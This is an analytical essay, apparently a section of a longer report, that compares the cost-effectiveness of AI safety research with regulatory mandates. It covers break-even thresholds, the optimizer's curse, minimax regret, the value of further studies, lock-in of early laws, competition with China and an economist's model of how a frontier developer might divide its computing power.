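A low number of actual attacks doesn't settle the matter either, because terrorists may be rare or the security measures may deter them. Attackers may also choose a train station instead if airports are well guarded, which corresponds to the risk that moves to uncovered developers in the earlier formula for mandates. Break-even analysis is most convincing when the required number is absurd on any reasonable assumption. Otherwise, it mainly shows which assumption people should argue about.

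### When rankings influenced decisions

Rankings work best for someone with a single budget, such as a health ministry. American regulators usually aren't in that position. If a workplace agency drops its limit on arsenic, the savings go to the companies that use arsenic, not to the highway agency. Morrall's arithmetic in comparing 2,000 lives with 27 is correct, but no official had the power to make that exchange.

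The law can also prevent officials from using a ranking. Carlin (2005), in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, notes that economic analyses of American environmental rules are almost always advisory. Most of the laws the EPA administers don't include economic efficiency among the criteria for action, and some forbid considering costs. An AI law that required its regulator to prevent catastrophic risk regardless of cost would likewise leave officials little room to use a ranking.

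There is still some evidence of influence. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to issue rules only when the benefits exceeded the costs, as far as the law allowed, and to set priorities by cost-effectiveness. Morrall compared 11 final rules from before the order with 15 from after it. The average cost per life saved fell from $30.4 million to $17 million, but the median rose from $1.3 million to $2.8 million. The order may have stopped a few very expensive rules without improving the typical one. Even that is uncertain, because the earlier average drops to about $20 million without one rule, the ban on DES in cattle feed.

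Agencies also seem to have rejected cost-ineffective proposals on their own. In Morrall's data, the median rejected rule cost $289 million per life saved, compared with $2 million for the median final rule. But Tengs's Harvard team found no relationship between a regulation's cost-effectiveness and whether it was implemented. If the team counted dozens of rejected controls as partly implemented, that could have hidden such a relationship.

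The US Office of Management and Budget became more cautious about ranking rules. In 1992, it published a ranking of 50 rules alongside the budget. A later table ranked only ten, by cost per year of life saved, and the office used it mainly to illustrate the problems with such rankings.

Analyses of a single decision have a better record. In the 1960s, Carlin co-wrote an analysis which found that proposed hydroelectric dams in the Grand Canyon weren't worth their cost. According to a study sponsored by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, such analysis stopped the dams. In 1985 an EPA analysis found that removing the remaining lead from petrol was worth the cost, and the agency went ahead. In each case, the analyst only had to show whether one proposal was better than its alternatives, not rank it correctly among hundreds of others.

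The history of leaded petrol also shows why some decisions come too early to be ranked. Heinzerling and two co-authors argued that nobody could have done the analysis in 1973, when the EPA first decided to reduce lead, because the necessary data came from the effects of that first rule. Carlin replied that officials could have used reasonable assumptions or described the benefits without numbers. He also suggested that when the final steps of a policy are much more expensive than the first, a government can take the cheap steps early and wait for better data before deciding on the rest. The incident reports that AI developers now have to file in California could supply such data if the state lets researchers use them.

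## Which estimates are too uncertain to rank

Estimates of the cost-effectiveness of research and mandates can both be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still rank the two correctly, if the same mistake affects both. A much smaller error can reverse the ranking if it affects only one estimate. Ranking them reliably therefore depends on which errors the estimates share as well as how large the errors are.

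### How far to trust each estimate

| Estimate | What it rests on | Gap between low and high figures | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of paperwork | Interviews and guesses about the work involved | About 6-fold for California's risk assessments | Always a cost |
| Research years per dollar | Programme staff's guesses about participants | At least 10-fold, from the rating of the topic alone | Almost certainly positive |
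| Risk reduced per dollar of safety spending | Assumption | About 110-fold | Probably positive |
| Effect of a mandate on risk | A few early studies, economic models and expert opinion | 30-fold for the change in behaviour alone | Disputed |

The 110-fold gap is between the $90 trillion per percentage point implied by Jones's baseline and the $0.8 trillion per point that the $400 billion package discussed earlier would cost under its most optimistic assumption. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a catastrophe.

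A regulator can check an estimate of hours after a year by asking companies how long the work took, but nobody can check an estimate of risk reduction that way. In the earlier example, a testing law cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.965 percent. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore 99 percent without the law and 99.035 percent with it, so survival would be almost no evidence about whether the law worked.

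The most reliable estimates are also the least important. Even a six-fold error in estimating a frontier developer's paperwork costs would equal only the cost of delaying one large model by about a month.

### A test for comparability

Errors in these estimates tend to multiply, so it helps to measure them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If an error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of being between a tenth of the estimate and ten times it.

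When two options prevent the same catastrophe, the value of a life doesn't affect how they rank, and neither does any other factor that multiplies both benefits. The baseline risk is the most important such factor, and people disagree widely about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be hard to cause.

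People who disagree about the baseline risk could still agree on a ranking. The testing law removes 3.5 percent of the risk, whatever the baseline is. Suppose a research programme with the same cost removes 0.7 percent. If the baseline risk is 10 percent, the law lowers it by 0.35 percentage points and the research by 0.07. If the baseline is 0.01 percent, the reductions are 0.00035 and 0.00007 points. The law reduces the risk five times as much in both cases.

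Only the errors that belong to one option alone can change the order:

chance that A is better than B = Φ(log₁₀ m ÷ √(a² + b²))

Here m is the median estimate of how many times more cost-effective A is than B, and a and b are the standard deviations, in orders of magnitude, of the errors specific to A and B. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. The formula assumes that these errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

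Suppose option A's estimated cost-effectiveness is 5 times option B's. Each estimate has its own error, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and both share a further error of 1.5 orders. The shared error cancels in the comparison, so the chance that A is better is Φ(0.70 ÷ 1.41), or 69 percent. Treating the shared error as two independent errors would raise each option's total error to 1.8 orders and lower that chance to 61 percent. This mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet that draws a new baseline risk for each option.

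The same formula gives the gap that the estimates must show before a ranking reaches a chosen level of confidence.

| Own error of each option | Gap for 80% confidence | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of an order of magnitude (a factor of 1.8) | 2 times | 2.8 times | 3.8 times |
| Half an order (a factor of 3.2) | 3.9 times | 8 times | 15 times |
| One order (a factor of 10) | 15 times | 65 times | 210 times |

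Estimates for two versions of the same mandate share most of their assumptions, so an analyst may be able to rank them even when one looks only two or three times better. Estimates for a research programme and a mandate share little beyond the baseline risk, the number of people at risk and the value of a life. A fairly generous guess is that the errors they don't share are a factor of ten for each. An estimate that one is five times as cost-effective as the other is then only weak evidence that it is better, although somebody who has to choose today should still follow it.

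Some factors that appear in both estimates don't cancel when the two are compared. If dangerous systems arrive soon, a mandate that works next year gains value while slow research loses it. If uncertainty about timing moves the two yields by half an order of magnitude in opposite directions, the gap between them moves by a full order of magnitude, and the 69 percent in the illustration falls to 66 percent. The baseline risk also doesn't cancel if the mandate deprives users of useful products, or if one option prevents ordinary accidents instead of extinction.

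### When a mandate may do harm

The test also fails if one option may make things worse, because a ratio can't meaningfully compare a harmful option with a useful one. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do much more harm than good if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. In that case, the paper is concerned with familiar problems such as inequality. Axios warns that slowing American companies could give China an advantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to prepare for slowing the riskiest AI research, but they are not certain that the benefits of doing so outweigh the downsides.

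A simpler calculation works here. Let g be the reduction in risk if the mandate works, h the increase if it backfires, and r what the same money would achieve through research. The mandate is better on average if

chance of backfiring < (g − r) ÷ (g + h)

Suppose the law lowers the risk by 0.035 points if it works and raises it by the same amount if it backfires, while research would lower it by 0.01 points. The law is better if the chance of backfiring is below 36 percent. If backfiring would do three times as much harm as success does good, the limit drops to 18 percent. If the alternative to the law is doing nothing, the limits are 50 and 25 percent.

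People who argue about whether "regulation" helps often have different laws in mind. A ban on training larger models could plausibly backfire by helping foreign competitors. A law that requires a few thousand hours of reporting a year seems much less likely to put China in the lead. Disagreement over whether regulation helps or harms is therefore a serious obstacle to ranking strict mandates, but a smaller one for the disclosure laws now in force in the United States, which are more likely to change little than to backfire.

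### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate on a list is probably too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, and picking the top option selects for both. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The table shows how far the highest estimate on a list typically exceeds that option's true value when all the options are equally good.

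| Options compared | Errors of half an order of magnitude | Errors of one order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 10 | 5.9 times | 35 times |
| 100 | 18 times | 320 times |

The option ranked first tends to be overestimated, and the problem gets worse when the list is longer or the evidence is thinner. Thin evidence matters because the options with the largest errors are the most likely to rank first or last. The expert survey of 105 research areas had both problems, and only three people rated the importance of the area that came first.

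In the Center for AI Safety's table of nine research programmes, the best is listed as about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. If all nine were equally good and each estimate had an error of a factor of ten, the best would typically look about 900 times as good as the worst. Much of the published range could therefore be noise. The modellers didn't estimate their errors in this form, but a factor of ten seems reasonable for figures that rest on staff members' memories of what participants worked on.

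### Correcting towards a prior

The remedy is to pull each estimate back towards a *prior*, which is what the analyst would expect of such an option before seeing the estimate. On a scale of orders of magnitude, the correction is a weighted average:

log(corrected) = w × log(estimate) + (1 − w) × log(prior), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The standard deviation τ measures how much options of this kind really differ, and σ is the error of the estimate. The larger σ is relative to τ, the further the estimate moves toward the prior, and a rough estimate moves nearly all the way.

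If every estimate has the same error, the correction narrows the range of the estimates but does not change their order. The correction reduces the range of the Center for AI Safety's nine estimates from 6,000-fold to about 8-fold if each has an error of one order of magnitude. The conference social still ranks first, but its lead over funding a talented scientist shrinks from about 170-fold to 3.5-fold.

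The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. In this invented example, a typical option yields 1 unit per million dollars, and true yields vary around that by a factor of about three.

| | Research grant | Audit programme |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated units per $1 million | 100 | 10 |
| Error, in orders of magnitude | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the estimate (w) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
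| Corrected units per $1 million | 2.5 | 6.3 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply an 83 percent chance that the research grant is better. After the correction, there is a 79 percent chance that the audit programme is better. The same reversal would happen to a mandate with a high but poorly supported estimate.

The reversal depends on the prior. The research grant keeps its lead if true yields vary by more than about 0.94 orders of magnitude, or if the typical option yields more than 4.6 units per million. Anyone who uses this correction to reject a promising option should therefore explain where the prior came from, and AI safety has hardly any track record on which to base one.

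### Karnofsky's objection to literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied this reasoning to charitable giving in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He criticized the practice of multiplying out a rough formula and funding whatever gives the largest number. This treats guesses like well-supported estimates, so it can direct money to the causes donors understand least. Karnofsky wanted donors to start from their general knowledge of how much good a donation does and adjust it only as far as the evidence justifies.

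An option's expected value can rise just because its estimate is more uncertain. Suppose option A has a median yield of 5 and an error of half an order of magnitude, while option B has a median yield of 1 and an error of a whole order. A has a 73 percent chance of being better, but B has the higher expected yield (14, compared with 9.7 for A) because it has a small chance of an enormous yield. If an analyst knew less about B and widened its error accordingly, B's expected value would rise further.

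In one version of the correction, more extreme estimates get smaller corrected values. Suppose the prior is a bell curve on an ordinary scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every estimate has an error as large as itself. An estimate of 1 is then corrected to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to 0.001. A donor who reasons this way can ignore promises of astronomical benefits that rest on thin evidence.

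Correcting on a scale of orders of magnitude penalizes high estimates much less. With the table's weight of 0.2, an estimate of 100 becomes 2.5 and an estimate of 10,000 becomes 6.3, so the larger estimate still ranks higher, though by a small margin. This scale seems to fit safety spending better, because the recorded differences in health and regulation are far too large for an ordinary bell curve. In the Harvard comparison of life-saving interventions, some saved money and others cost billions of dollars per year of life gained.

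Karnofsky is right that an estimate should carry less weight when its evidence is weak, but his argument can't determine how much less without a prior. The argument also doesn't inherently favor mandates or research. The estimated benefits of both depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

### What must be true to break even

Break-even analysis, familiar from counter-terrorism, avoids estimating the benefit. For a programme meant to prevent extinction, the break-even point is its cost divided by the value of the lives at risk. With 330 million Americans at $10 million each, a $10 billion programme gives

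$10 billion ÷ (330 million × $10 million) = 0.000003

The programme is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the risk that everyone dies by about three in a million. The other costs in the table come from earlier sections.

| Option | Cost | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| First-year paperwork under New York's RAISE Act, high estimate for 15 developers | $12 million | 4 in a billion |
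| An equipped CAISI for a year | $84 million | 25 in a billion |
| A hypothetical national programme | $10 billion | 3,000 in a billion |
| The ten-year package against global catastrophes | $400 billion | 120,000 in a billion |

These thresholds are easier to judge as shares of the baseline risk, which cancels out in a ranking but matters when deciding whether a programme is worth funding. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, the $10 billion programme has to remove 0.003 percent of that risk. If the risk is 1 percent, the share is 0.03 percent. But if the risk is 1 in 100,000, the programme has to remove 30 percent of it, and somebody who shares the RAND scientist's doubts might reasonably refuse to pay.

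Break-even analysis can show that an option is worth doing, but it can't show which one to do first. Almost any option passes the test for people who think the risk is 1 percent or more. If one $10 billion programme lowers the risk by 10 in a million and another lowers it by 1,000 in a million, both pass, although the second achieves a hundred times as much. Ranking them by how far they exceed the threshold would require the estimates of risk reduction that the method was meant to avoid.

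It can also make approval too easy. Most people have no sense of the difference between three in a million and three in ten billion, so "surely it helps that much" is a poor argument for a programme. The question covers only how much an option helps, so an option that might raise the risk also needs the calculation for backfiring laws.

Jackson and Frelinger (2025) address the break-even question in a RAND report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. RAND's topic page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* describes their aim as finding "what must be true" for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify the costs. According to its subtitle, the report covers disasters ranging from industrial accidents to extinction.

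Break-even analysis is more informative when it includes smaller disasters, because people have some experience of how often these happen. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. RAND puts the damage at more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. If AI caused accidents of that size, a testing centre that cost $84 million a year would pay for itself in the United States by preventing one every 60 years. A mandate that cost $1 billion a year would have to prevent one every five years, which is demanding. A few years of incident reports could show whether such accidents happen often enough for the mandate to do that.

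### Choosing the smallest regret

Someone who can't assign probabilities can still choose by *minimax regret*. An option's regret is how much less it yields than the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In an invented example, the options cost the same, and safety rules may turn out either to reduce risk or to backfire.

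| Option | Units if rules reduce risk | Units if rules backfire | Largest regret, research and mandate only | Largest regret, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| A new mandate | 90 | −20 | 50 | 80 |
| Repeal of existing rules | −50 | 60 | – | 140 |

Minimax regret selects the mandate when the only options are research and the mandate. If repeal is added to the list, the rule selects research instead, even though it wouldn't select repeal itself. This is the main objection to minimax regret, because the order of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is listed. In politics, the person who writes the list could exploit this dependence.

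Minimax regret also does not use evidence about which circumstances are more likely. In the example, the mandate has the higher expected benefit whenever the chance that rules reduce risk is above about 45 percent. An analyst who is 90 percent sure that rules reduce risk would choose the mandate, but minimax regret with all three options would still select research.

Fist and colleagues use a looser definition of low regret. They count a measure if it costs little or brings clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. It should also avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that others could misuse. They found 23 such measures, including ways to give the government more insight into automated AI research.

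Such a list is a sensible place to start when people disagree about whether stricter measures would help or harm. But it gives more weight to the regret of acting needlessly than to the regret of doing too little. If the severe risks are real, a government that took only cheap steps could regret it far more than one that wasted some money. Fist and colleagues partly address this by proposing thresholds beyond which companies would get incentives to redirect effort away from the riskiest research. They also warn that a government without a plan may give in to a public backlash and adopt a worse policy, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

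### Spreading the money

Funding some of everything, another common answer, reduces the expected benefit if one option has the highest expected benefit per dollar at every level of spending. Investors diversify to make large losses less likely, but a funder who only wants to save as many lives as possible has no such reason to do so.

The case for spreading funding is much stronger when returns diminish. Suppose spending x million dollars yields 20√x units of benefit for research and 10√x for audits. With $100 million, research alone yields 200 units. The best split gives research $80 million and audits $20 million, and yields 224, so a twofold difference in yield justifies a fourfold difference in funding. The split also limits the damage from a mistake. If the analyst has the two formulas the wrong way round, it yields 179 units, compared with 100 for spending everything on research.

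In its paper on AI accidents, RAND expects managing AI risk to take a mix of resilience and response measures. Companies could cap the number of orders an AI agent may place per hour, power companies could keep manual controls working, and data centre operators could develop ways to shut down one customer's AI without cutting off the others. Many of these measures help with several kinds of failure, so their value depends less on predicting which failure comes first. RAND also notes that a company may decide against protecting itself because the failures of less careful businesses could affect it anyway. Cooperation between companies or government leadership could help with that.

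People can use a portfolio as an excuse to avoid hard judgments. Splitting money evenly between research and mandates implies a judgment about their relative value, which usually nobody defends. Small shares are useless for projects that yield little until they are complete, such as a secure computing facility. Adding an option with a negative expected benefit makes the portfolio worse unless it makes another option more effective.

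### Paying for better estimates

When a ranking is too uncertain, a study may be worth more than an immediate decision. In the earlier choice between research and the new mandate, with a 50 percent chance that rules reduce risk, the mandate has an expected yield of 35 units, compared with 30 for research. A study that showed whether the rules reduce risk would let the decision-maker choose the mandate if they do and research if they don't. This would raise the expected yield to 60 units, so the study is worth 25 units more than choosing the mandate now. If research yields 30 units for $100 million, gaining 25 units from further research at the same rate would cost about $83 million.

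A study that is right only 70 percent of the time raises the expected yield to 43.5 units, a gain of 8.5 units, worth $28 million. A study that is right 55 percent of the time adds only a quarter of a unit, because an unfavourable result would lower the mandate's expected yield to 29.5 units, and switching to research would then gain almost nothing.

*AI as Normal Technology* treats reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal in itself. The comparability test helps show which uncertainty to reduce. In the earlier illustration, learning the exact baseline risk leaves the chance of a correct ranking at 69 percent, because errors in baseline risk cancel out of the comparison. Halving the error specific to one option raises that chance to 73 percent if the estimated gap stays the same. A funder who wants to compare research with mandates should therefore pay for studies of how laws change developers'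 behaviour before another survey on the probability of doom.

American terrorism insurance offers a model for estimating losses without past data. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a federal programme, TRIP, that requires insurers each year to estimate the total losses from scenarios they have never seen. These include a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms. A similar exercise for AI would improve estimates of how much an accident costs more than estimates of how likely an accident is or how many accidents a mandate would prevent.

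The strongest objection to this approach is the delay it causes. In the example with the 70 percent study, waiting is worthwhile only if the delay forfeits less than about a fifth of the eventual benefit. A funder who expects dangerous systems within two years may not have time for a three-year study.

### Refusing to rank

Some uncertainty may be too deep for any of these methods. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways people can be ignorant of the effects of their actions. In the simpler case, any small act, such as helping a stranger across the road, may change who is born centuries later. We have no more reason to expect these distant effects to be good than bad, so Greaves thinks we can ignore them. In the harder case, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones,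 but no clear way to weigh them.

Strict AI mandates seem too uncertain to rank. Slowing the leading American companies could give safety researchers more time, but it could also let less careful developers catch up. There are specific reasons to think either could happen, so neither can be dismissed like a chance effect whose opposite is just as likely.

Analysts can express this uncertainty as a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and rank an option higher only if its expected yield is higher across the whole range. In the example, suppose experts put the chance that rules reduce risk between 30 and 70 percent. The mandate's expected yield then runs from 13 to 57 units, and research yields 30, so neither ranks above the other. If better evidence narrowed the range to 50 to 80 percent, the mandate would yield between 35 and 68 units and would rank first.

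Critics object that refusing to rank doesn't remove the need to choose. A legislature that votes down a mandate because nobody can foresee its effects has still made a decision, and the effects of having no mandate are just as hard to foresee. Improving one option also may not make the two rankable. If a redesign adds 5 units to the mandate's yield in every case, its range becomes 18 to 62, and it still can't be ranked above or below research. The redesigned mandate is plainly better than the old one, but that doesn't help in choosing between it and research.

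The objection is convincing against anyone who treats cluelessness as a reason to do nothing, but less so against someone who refuses to rank two options only when the evidence can't separate them. A legislator may have no idea whether a strict audit law would do more good than research, and can still tell that one of two otherwise identical audit laws costs half as much.

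## Whether research should come before mandates

People often argue about whether research or regulation should come first when they can't tell from the estimates which removes more risk per dollar. Some want to fund research now and regulate once safety methods are good enough to require. Others want rules now because they expect companies to neglect costly safety work until a law makes them do it.

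### The argument for research first

The argument has five premises:

1. A dollar of research removes more risk than a dollar spent complying with a mandate.
2. The two dollars are comparable.
3. They come out of one budget, or pay for the time of the same people.
4. Developers will adopt what researchers find even if no law makes them.
5. Regulation can wait until the methods mature.

Somebody who denies any one of these can still agree that research deserves more money. The conclusion that mandates should wait needs all five.

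Research probably removes more risk per dollar than paperwork does. The research field is small, with worldwide safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate that Impatient_Longtermist cites. That figure is old, but a field of roughly that size should still have good unfunded projects. A technique that works can also spread cheaply to every developer, while each developer has to pay for its own compliance every year.

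"Compliance" covers very different things. A quarterly report may remove no risk, but when a law requires better protection for model weights, the money spent on compliance pays for that protection. Defenders of the premise can point out that the American state laws mostly require documents, but this doesn't show that research is more cost-effective than a mandate for testing or security. Nobody has measured how much risk either research or such a mandate removes.

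### Whose dollar it is

Spending on research is hard to compare with spending on mandates because different people pay. Suppose a foundation spends $2 million on a campaign that raises the chance of a law passing by 10 percentage points, and the law would cost companies $50 million and yield 10 units of benefit. The campaign's expected benefit is then one unit, and its expected cost to companies is $5 million.

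| Option | Cost counted | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign, counting only the foundation's money | $2 million | 0.5 |
| Campaign, counting everyone's money | $7 million | 0.14 |
| Research grant | The grant | 0.3 |

The campaign is more cost-effective than the research from the foundation's standpoint, but less cost-effective from society's. People who argue for doing research first by comparing it with total compliance costs are taking society's standpoint, usually without saying so.

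A foundation need not take that standpoint. A cost doesn't disappear because somebody else pays it, but a dollar need not count equally no matter who loses it. The campaign and the research are equally cost-effective if the foundation counts each dollar that companies lose as 27 cents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects frontier rules to bind about five to ten American companies with very large budgets. A foundation that could otherwise save a life for a few thousand dollars may reasonably value those companies' money at much less than 27 cents on the dollar. A legislature doesn't have this reason to discount the companies' losses, because the companies, their shareholders and their customers are all part of the public it serves.

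### One budget, or the same people

Dropping a mandate doesn't move the money companies would have spent on compliance into research. The argument that mandates take resources from research is more convincing for staff. Few people can design a good test for dangerous abilities, and both researchers and regulators want to hire them. If 200 people had the skill and a new law took up the time of 60, 30 percent of the specialists would be unavailable for research until others learned the work.

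Some of those 60 would have run the same tests anyway, and higher pay would attract newcomers, so the loss should shrink after a few years. The shortage also limits what a mandate can do. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, argues that a required evaluation before release constrains a developer only as far as the evaluator has the capacity to carry it out. The shortage is therefore a reason to train more evaluators, whichever policy comes first.

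### Adoption without a law

Companies have adopted some safety practices without being legally required to. In August 2024, before any of the American frontier laws took effect, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all the company policies it studied set capability thresholds. Developers also committed to evaluating their models, protecting the weights and adding safeguards as models approached those thresholds. New methods could spread the same way, especially if they also make a model more useful to customers.

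The doubt concerns methods that cost a company money or time. According to Gilson, Jones describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two careless companies in the earlier example. The weakening of voluntary commitments described earlier fits this account.

Companies could agree among themselves to slow development, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could count as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. An existing statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection. The law firm therefore expects companies to need the government's involvement, and possibly a new exemption from Congress.

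The ranking depends heavily on how widely companies adopt safety methods voluntarily. Suppose, using invented figures, that existing methods would cut a risk by 10 percent if every developer used them, and that methods from a research programme would cut it by 50 percent. Without a law, developers responsible for 30 percent of the risk use the best available method. With a law, that share rises to 90 percent.

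| | Existing methods | Researched methods |
|---|---|---|
| No law (30% adoption) | 3% of the risk removed | 15% |
| Law (90% adoption) | 9% | 45% |

Research alone adds 12 points and a mandate alone adds 6, so research ranks first if they cost the same. Together they add 42 points, but an analyst who evaluated them separately would expect only 18. The other 24 come from developers who use the new methods only because of the law.

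Successful research raises the value of a mandate from 6 points to 30, and a mandate raises the value of research from 12 points to 36. Someone who funds research first because it ranks higher, and then rejects the mandate because of its old score, would give up most of the available benefit.

The interaction disappears if companies would adopt the new methods anyway. If 85 percent adopted them voluntarily, the law would add only 2.5 points after the research succeeds. Evidence on whether companies voluntarily adopt *costly* methods would therefore help settle the argument more than another estimate of what research achieves.

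### Waiting for better methods

Supporters of waiting worry that an early law would lock in today's methods. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defends a careful version of this view, in which the government avoids overregulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. It also rejects the idea that safety always slows progress, and looks for policies that reduce risk with little effect on innovation.

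The difficulty is that laws take time to pass and come into force. To see how much this matters in the example above, suppose the new methods take four years to develop and a law takes three years to pass and come into force. The table gives the average share of each year's risk removed over ten years.

| Course of action | Average share of risk removed |
|---|---|
| Research, and never a law | 10.2% |
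| Research, then start work on a law | 19.2% |
| Research, with a law ready to take effect one year after the methods mature | 25.2% |
| Research and a law, both started now | 28.8% |
| Both started now, but the law locks in the old methods | 7.2% |

Nearly all the loss from waiting comes after the research has succeeded, in the years when better methods exist but most developers don't have to use them. A law that locks in old methods is worse than no law, because it stops developers who would have adopted the better methods from doing so.

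Starting research and a mandate now is better than waiting to begin work on a law if the chance of lock-in is below 44 percent. It is better than preparing the law in advance only if that chance is below about 17 percent. Preparing in advance therefore looks like the best choice for rules that specify technical methods, where lock-in is a serious danger. Lock-in is much less of a concern for a duty to report incidents.

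One way to prepare is to set thresholds for redirecting risky research, as the Institute for Progress proposes. This still depends on someone measuring the thresholds correctly and on politicians keeping their word.

### The argument for mandates first

People who favor introducing mandates before doing more research argue that if competition makes companies skip costly safety measures, further research will mainly produce more measures that companies don't use. They add that some requirements are worth imposing with today's methods, that rules would give researchers information they can't get otherwise, that the chance to legislate may pass, and that the costs are bearable.

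The companies and their staff provide some support for the first point. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* asks Congress to build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI has every reason to support rules it already follows, particularly if one federal law would spare it a series of stricter state ones, and this is a good reason to doubt that its framework would change much. The same doubt doesn't apply to the employees' request, since pacing would cost their employers a great deal.

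Requiring something useful today is harder. ARI (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks, independent checks on whether companies meet them, and government access to information about models that companies use only internally. The minimum standards would close a gap in California's law, which lets developers weaken their own frameworks. But someone has to define an adequate framework, and no one knows how to do that for keeping a very capable system under control. Supporters can fairly reply that the government doesn't need to solve alignment before it requires developers to secure their data centres. Their case is strong for security and incident reporting but much weaker for a general safety standard.

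A weak method can also be worth requiring if the mandate is cheap. In the adoption example, the mandate adds half as much as the research, so it is more cost-effective if it costs less than half as much.

The information a mandate produces could be worth more than its direct effect. If access to companies' incident reports and internal tests let researchers find the better methods a year sooner, the law would remove 45 percent of that year's risk instead of 9 percent. The extra 36 points are four times what the law achieves in a year with the old methods. This gain depends on researchers seeing the reports, which a confidential filing to a state office doesn't ensure.

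In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin describes a Congress more willing to act after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. He reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. A strong AI bill would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks an override would be hard to achieve. He suggests starting with popular measures, such as making companies prevent the theft of model weights, and with bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

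Given these numbers, it is risky to assume that Congress could act quickly once researchers are ready. But the same numbers suggest that pursuing mandates first might lead to years of campaigning and no mandate, whereas research can continue whoever is president.

### What China would do

Many critics of mandates accept rules on how people use AI but object to rules on how companies develop it. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, says regulating use is feasible and already under way in areas such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. He argues that regulating frontier development is a separate problem with its own structural challenges. Critics most often cite competition with China, because American rules don't bind Chinese developers.

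ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown in American AI would slow Chinese AI too, contrary to the usual assumption. It puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow the American ones so closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy techniques that others have already proved, and benefit from leaks. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would wait longer for something to copy, so ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay the same or perhaps widen. Limiting the computing power that American companies can use for research would reduce their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

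This weakens the objection without removing it. Delaying a public release doesn't stop a spy from stealing the weights beforehand, so a delay without better security could shrink the lead. The estimates of the gap are also rough, and a country that could no longer copy might invest more in its own research.

### Gan's model of who should pay

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, treats research and regulation together rather than as separate choices. In its model, a regulator decides how an AI company divides its computing power. Gan uses the model to study what the company should give up to do more safety research.

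The company can use its chips to serve customers, do *capability research* to build stronger models, or do safety research. At "full speed", it uses 45 percent of its computing power for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. The model covers the 18 months from AI that can fully automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Computing power doubles every six months.

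During this period, the danger of losing control of AI at any moment is

danger per month = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

*State risk* accumulates for as long as a model of a given ability is in use. *Step risk* comes from each advance in ability, however quickly the company makes it. The stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers all later risk by the same proportion. Adding up the risk over the whole period gives a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this chance at 75 percent if development runs at full speed.

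The regulator has a *service budget*, a limit on how much value customers may lose. In the main case, it is 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months. No ability may arrive more than 12 months late. This rule represents the risk that a rival might catch up.

Customers' value rises with the square root of the computing power that serves them, so the first cuts cost them relatively little. Their share can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, a drop of more than a fifth, before they lose 11.5 percent of the value. Safety research then rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. The timing of this extra research makes a large difference:

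| Rule, with customers giving up the computing power | Share for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
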